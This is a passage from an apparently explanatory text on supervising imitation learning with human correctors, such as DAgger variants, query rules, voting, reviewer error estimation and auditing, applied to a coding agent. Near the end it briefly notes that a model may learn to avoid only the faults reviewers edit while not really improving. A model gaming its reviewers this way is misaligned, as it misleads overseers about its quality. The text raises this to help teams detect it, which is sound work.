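|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person the fewest times but kept them working the longest. By these figures, it takes less of their time than LazyDAgger only if each interruption adds at least as much time as 52 actions. For the coding agent's reviewers, an interruption adds only about as much time as five actions, so ThriftyDAgger would take more than twice as much of their time per attempt as LazyDAgger. The extra human data may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate, but probably not all of it, because a version without the novelty test still used 35 human actions per attempt and reached only 49%.

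ThriftyDAgger looked better when people had other work to do. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 with both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger. Participants also found more pairs in the game with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger (33 compared with 21).

A coding agent would need substitutes for these measurements. The team could sample several next actions and check whether they conflict, and could train a small model to predict whether an attempt will pass its tests. The predicted gap between agent and reviewer is the riskiest measure to use when reviewers hold false beliefs. If a reviewer always deletes a correct timestamp conversion, the gap is largest where the agent is right, so the system would keep sending those states to that reviewer.

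### Stopping once the answer is clear

When correctors make random slips, a good rule should distinguish between a state the learner knows too little about and one where reviewers are merely inconsistent. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, give such a rule. The learner estimates how often the corrector would choose each action in state $s$. Let $m(s)$ be the lead of the most common action over the next, and let $\Delta(s)$ be the largest distance between that estimate and any other model that still fits the past labels. In the simplest version, the learner asks for a label when

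$$m(s)\le 2\Delta(s)$$

The agent asks for a label only if the remaining uncertainty could change which action ranks first. Suppose the coding agent estimates that reviewers run the full set of tests 70% of the time and a single test 30% of the time, a lead of 0.4. If $\Delta$ is 0.25, the agent asks. Once more labels have reduced $\Delta$ to 0.15, it stops, even though reviewers still disagree.

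As in NAILGUN's guarantee, the bound on the number of queries has one term that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the corrector's true lead. States with a lead smaller than $\varepsilon$ add to the bound separately, but only if the clean expert would visit them. The guarantee therefore holds even if a reviewer is confused by states that only an agent's mistakes lead to. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that methods like AggreVaTe, in which the corrector finishes the task, can need exponentially many rollouts if the corrector is noisy.

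They tested the rule on CartPole, a simulated game of balancing a pole on a cart, with programs as experts. Their learner needed far fewer queries than DAgger but took more rounds to reach the top score. The exact rule requires too much computation for large networks, and their network had a single hidden layer of four units. The disagreement between copies in ThriftyDAgger is a substitute for $\Delta$ that requires less computation.

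This rule also fails on false beliefs, but in the opposite way from the predicted gap. The reviewer with the log files always gives the same answer, so the lead is large and the learner soon stops querying.

### Keeping some reviews random

Any rule of this kind can miss a mistake that the learner makes confidently. LazyDAgger's only two failures in the fabric trials occurred because the system did not request help when the true gap was large. A team should therefore also review a random sample of the attempts that the rule did not flag, and record each attempt's probability of being chosen.

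Suppose the rule flags 200 of 1,000 attempts, and reviewers find mistakes in 120 of them. They also read 40 of the other 800, chosen at random, and find mistakes in four. Of the attempts they reviewed, 52% contain mistakes. But four in 40 suggests about 80 faulty attempts among the 800, so the agent's overall rate is nearer 20%, and the rule has missed about two-fifths of the faulty attempts. Because the random sample is so small, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 20 to 190. The team needs a larger random sample if it plans to rely on the rule.

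### When a second opinion is worth its cost

If each of $2N+1$ reviewers independently gives the right answer with probability $p$, and there are two possible answers, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{2N+1}{i}p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, used this formula to study when a team should pay for another label on an old example rather than label a new one. Three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time reach 97.2% accuracy by majority vote, and further reviewers add little. Three who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4%.

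Majority voting catches fewer faults than a single reviewer does when each reviewer catches them less than half the time. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers flagged only 31% of breaches of a subtle rule. If three such people work independently, a majority of them will flag a breach 23% of the time, and at least one will flag it 67% of the time. For faults that people tend to overlook, it is better to check everything that anyone flagged than to require a majority.

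In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, buying new examples worked better when there were few examples and labels were fairly accurate, because the model was still improving quickly with more data. Buying repeated labels worked better when labels were poor and more data had stopped helping much, or when the examples themselves were expensive. With 60% accurate labels and examples that cost three times as much as labels, five labels per example worked better than one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

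An agent's attempts take little effort to generate, but each additional reviewer has to read the whole history. A second label on the same attempt therefore takes nearly as much work as a first label on a new one. When 10% of labels are wrong, this favours labelling new attempts over relabelling old ones for most of the training data.

It helps to be selective about which corrections to repeat. Choosing the examples whose labels were most evenly split did worse than giving every example the same number of labels. Examples with three matching labels were never relabelled, even when all three were wrong, while a few contested ones received most of the new labels. Sheng and colleagues instead calculated the chance that the current majority is wrong, without assuming anything about the labellers' accuracy. This chance is 6% after three matching labels and 31% after two against one. They combined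 it with the model's own uncertainty. The combined method averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for equal labelling, and did better on all 12 datasets.

These experiments used simulated errors, and the researchers list correlated errors as a topic for future study. Voting can also make real people's labels more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) reports that a majority vote of five people reduced the typical error of emotion ratings from 1.57 to 0.99. Voting among language models may help less. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a majority vote of five models labelling harmful election posts agreed slightly less well with people, perhaps because models often make the same mistakes.

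### Finding out whom to trust

A simple vote gives a careless reviewer as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They were thinking of patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. The method alternates between two calculations:

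1. Given the current error rates, estimate how likely each possible answer is to be the true one.
2. Given those probabilities, estimate how often each person gives each answer when another is true.

A model that estimates each annotator's error rate assigns a high rate to someone who often disagrees with otherwise reliable colleagues, and gives that person's answers less weight in the next pass. The estimates need a fair number of items that several people have labelled, and they may not be worth the trouble. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simple voting beat such models with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. A correction loop rarely has that many people per item, so the result may differ there.

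The method can't detect a mistake that most reviewers share. If two reviewers learned about the log files from the outdated manual and a third checked the server, the third will look unreliable. A team can prevent this by including some items whose answers it has verified independently.

Reliability can also vary by subject. In Sekhari and colleagues' experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, each of several experts chose the right action for one range of cart positions and acted randomly elsewhere. The learner followed whichever expert it could predict most confidently, and it learned to balance the pole although no single expert could. Reviewers working outside their own field may be consistently wrong instead of random, and a learner using this rule would then follow them because their answers would be predictable.

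Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MEGA-DAgger*, chose between conflicting corrections by measured quality instead of agreement. Five scripted drivers, each of which steered the wrong way with 50% probability, taught a simulated racing car to overtake. When a driver's correction became unsafe, the method stopped the attempt and deleted the preceding 70 steps. Where different drivers had acted in very similar situations, it kept the action with the best combined score for safety and speed and assigned it to all of those situations.

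The trained car overtook in 78% of races and collided in 21%. Its teachers averaged 65% and 35%, and tended to crash in different places. The deletions seem to have mattered more than the conflict rule. Performance declined after about 300 training attempts, possibly because some bad corrections still got through and accumulated.

Under this approach, one good reviewer can prevail over four mistaken ones, which could not happen in a vote. For a coding agent, the score would have to come from tests or some other outcome. The method also depends on recognising similar states. When Sun and colleagues made the similarity test too loose, it merged situations that needed different actions, and the car failed to learn. Two coding histories can also look almost identical but need different fixes.

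A less accurate corrector is sometimes good enough. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained a policy to assign patients to physicians by copying an optimisation program. Letting the program stop within 2% of the best solution produced a comparable policy with about half the computation. People's errors are less uniform than the program's, so a team should check how cheaper reviewers perform on each type of task before relying on them.

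### Combining several corrections of one text

Three reviewers will rarely edit an email the same way, so there is often no majority version. Splitting each edit into its smallest changes, as Jeong and colleagues did for clinical notes, makes the edits comparable. Voting on each change would still discard a correct fix that only one reviewer thought of.

A two-stage procedure probably works better. Reviewers first edit the draft separately, and the team pools all their changes. Different reviewers then compare each change with the original wording, without knowing which is which, and choose one. Reviewers usually find it easier to recognise a fault they are shown than to find it themselves, and because each choice has only two options, the calculations for voting apply again.

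When a correction combines changes from several reviewers, someone has to read the result, because changes that work separately can conflict. Suppose one reviewer fixes a timestamp bug by making a function return local time, and another fixes it by converting the function's output to local time. Accepting both changes converts the time twice. For code, it is safer to choose one complete correction from those that have passed their tests.

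### Giving reviewers an AI critic

A team could also have a model flag suspected faults before a reviewer starts. This might help most with omissions and subtle breaches, but it can also introduce errors.

Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 subtle faults, and reviewers alone would catch 31. A critic flags 60 of them and reviewers act on 80% of those flags, which fixes 48. If reviewers still find 31% of the other 40, the total fixed is about 60. If they search less carefully because the critic seems thorough, and find only 10%, the total is 52. Now suppose the critic also raises 50 false alarms, and reviewers accept 20 of them, each of which adds a fault. The net gain over unaided reviewers then falls from between 21 and 29 faults to between 1 and 9.

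These numbers are invented, but a team can measure its own by using the critic in a random half of its reviews. The test drafts should include passages known to be right as well as planted faults, so that the team can also measure false alarms. Asking reviewers to finish their own pass before they see the critic's suggestions should protect their independent judgement, though it takes more time.

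The critic should not be graded only on how well it agrees with reviewers, because a critic that misses the same errors they do would still score well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority of human coders than with individual coders, and warned that majorities can override defensible minority readings.

### Auditing the coding agent's reviewers

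To find out how often its reviewers are wrong, the coding team draws 200 corrections at random, each from a different attempt. A second person sees the state, the agent's action and the reviewer's correction, with the two actions in random order and no names. The second person judges 20 of the corrections wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, and its margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{200}}\approx0.04$$

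so the true rate is probably between about 6% and 14%.

Auditors can be wrong too. If they reject 5% of good corrections and miss 10% of bad ones, a measured error rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of only about 6%. The 20 apparent errors are therefore worth checking again, ideally by running both actions or consulting an outside source.

At 12 minutes per correction, this audit takes 40 hours, as long as 150 short takeovers. Auditing every correction in a takeover would save reading time, but errors tend to cluster within a takeover, so the estimate would be less precise than its sample size suggests. Another option is to audit 50 corrections per round, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and combine the rounds while the error rate looks stable.

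To see whether a vote would help, the team can compare three plans for using its 3,000 reviews, assuming that errors are independent and that each state has one tempting wrong answer.

| Plan | Corrections obtained | Expected wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer each | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Three reviewers each, majority vote | 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% |
| Two reviewers, and a third only if they disagree | About 1,380 | 39 | 2.8% |

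The last plan gives the same answers as the full vote, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. The first two reviewers disagree 18% of the time, so each correction takes 2.18 reviews on average.

If reviewers' mistakes are random slips, the 2,700 right answers from single reviews are probably more useful for training than the 972 from full votes, because the slips partly cancel out. Full votes are more useful for the test set and for actions that can do lasting damage.

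If all three reviewers share the same mistake, the error rate stays at 10% under every plan. If 6 of the 10 percentage points come from a shared belief and 4 from slips, a vote reduces the rate only to about 6.5%. The team can check whether reviewers share mistakes by giving the 20 wrong cases to two new reviewers. If errors are independent, each should get about two wrong. If each repeats the original mistake in 12 or more, buying votes wastes money.

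Sorting the errors by task is just as informative. If 25 of the 200 corrections concerned timestamps and 16 of those were wrong, the error rate would be 64% for timestamps and about 2% for everything else. The remedy would be to check the server's settings and correct the manual rather than hire more reviewers.

This audit covers only the steps that reviewers changed. If they correct three steps of a 50-step attempt, a 10% error rate means an average of 0.3 wrong corrections per attempt. If 2% of the other 47 steps contain a mistake they should have caught, they also miss almost one mistake per attempt. Measuring these missed mistakes requires a second sample, drawn from steps that reviewers read and left unchanged.

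### What to record and what to watch for

Most of these checks are impossible unless the team keeps the right records from the start. For each correction, the log should contain:

- the model version, the complete state, the agent's action and the correction
- the reviewer, the type of task and the time spent
- why the system chose this attempt, and how likely it was to choose it
- any outside information or AI suggestion the reviewer used
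- test results before and after, and any later audit result

Each round should also include blind ratings of raw drafts from the new and old models, and a set of planted faults. About 80 planted faults per round are enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 80% to 60%. Items with planted faults must stay out of the training data.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Edits shrink but blind quality ratings stay flat | Reviewers read less closely, or the remaining faults are harder to see | Check the catch rate on planted faults, have some people write from scratch, and stop rewarding small edits |
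| Disagreement clusters in one type of task | Unclear instructions, differences of taste, or a belief that only some reviewers hold | Withhold those corrections from training until someone settles the question |
| The same correction returns every round | The model can't learn it, or the correction is wrong | Run both actions from the same state and compare the outcomes |
| The model matches reviewers better but completes no more tasks | The model is learning a recurring error | Audit by task type and add verified examples |
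| More mistakes turn up in the random sample | The calling rule misses confident mistakes | Shift time from flagged to random attempts and retrain the rule |
| Reviewers often add facts from outside the state | The model lacks an input | Supply the input, or keep those edits out of training |

Reviewers' edits should shrink as a model improves, but they can also shrink when it hasn't improved. If the model's unedited drafts are getting better, blind raters should prefer them to the old model's. If ratings are flat and reviewers still catch as many planted faults as before, the model may have learned to avoid only the faults that people edit.

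When disagreements cluster, the team should find out why before settling them by vote. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, reports that voting can silence minority views on subjective questions such as toxicity, and describes a shift towards treating disagreement as useful information. If two reviewers want short commit messages and one wants long ones, the team has to choose a style or let the model follow each user's preference. A disagreement about whether a log file uses UTC is factual, so the team can settle it by checking the server.

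When every reviewer shares a mistaken belief, they won't disagree about it, so a repeated correction is a better clue to the mistake than disagreement is. The clue is stronger if the agent's original action passes the tests and the corrected one doesn't.

Once the team has confirmed a recurring error, it should fix past corrections as well as future ones. Methods like DAgger keep the old mistakes in the data, where they can outnumber the new answers for many rounds. The team should use the log to find every past correction with that error, remove or relabel it, and retrain from a model version that predates the error. It should then test the new model on verified examples from that type of task.
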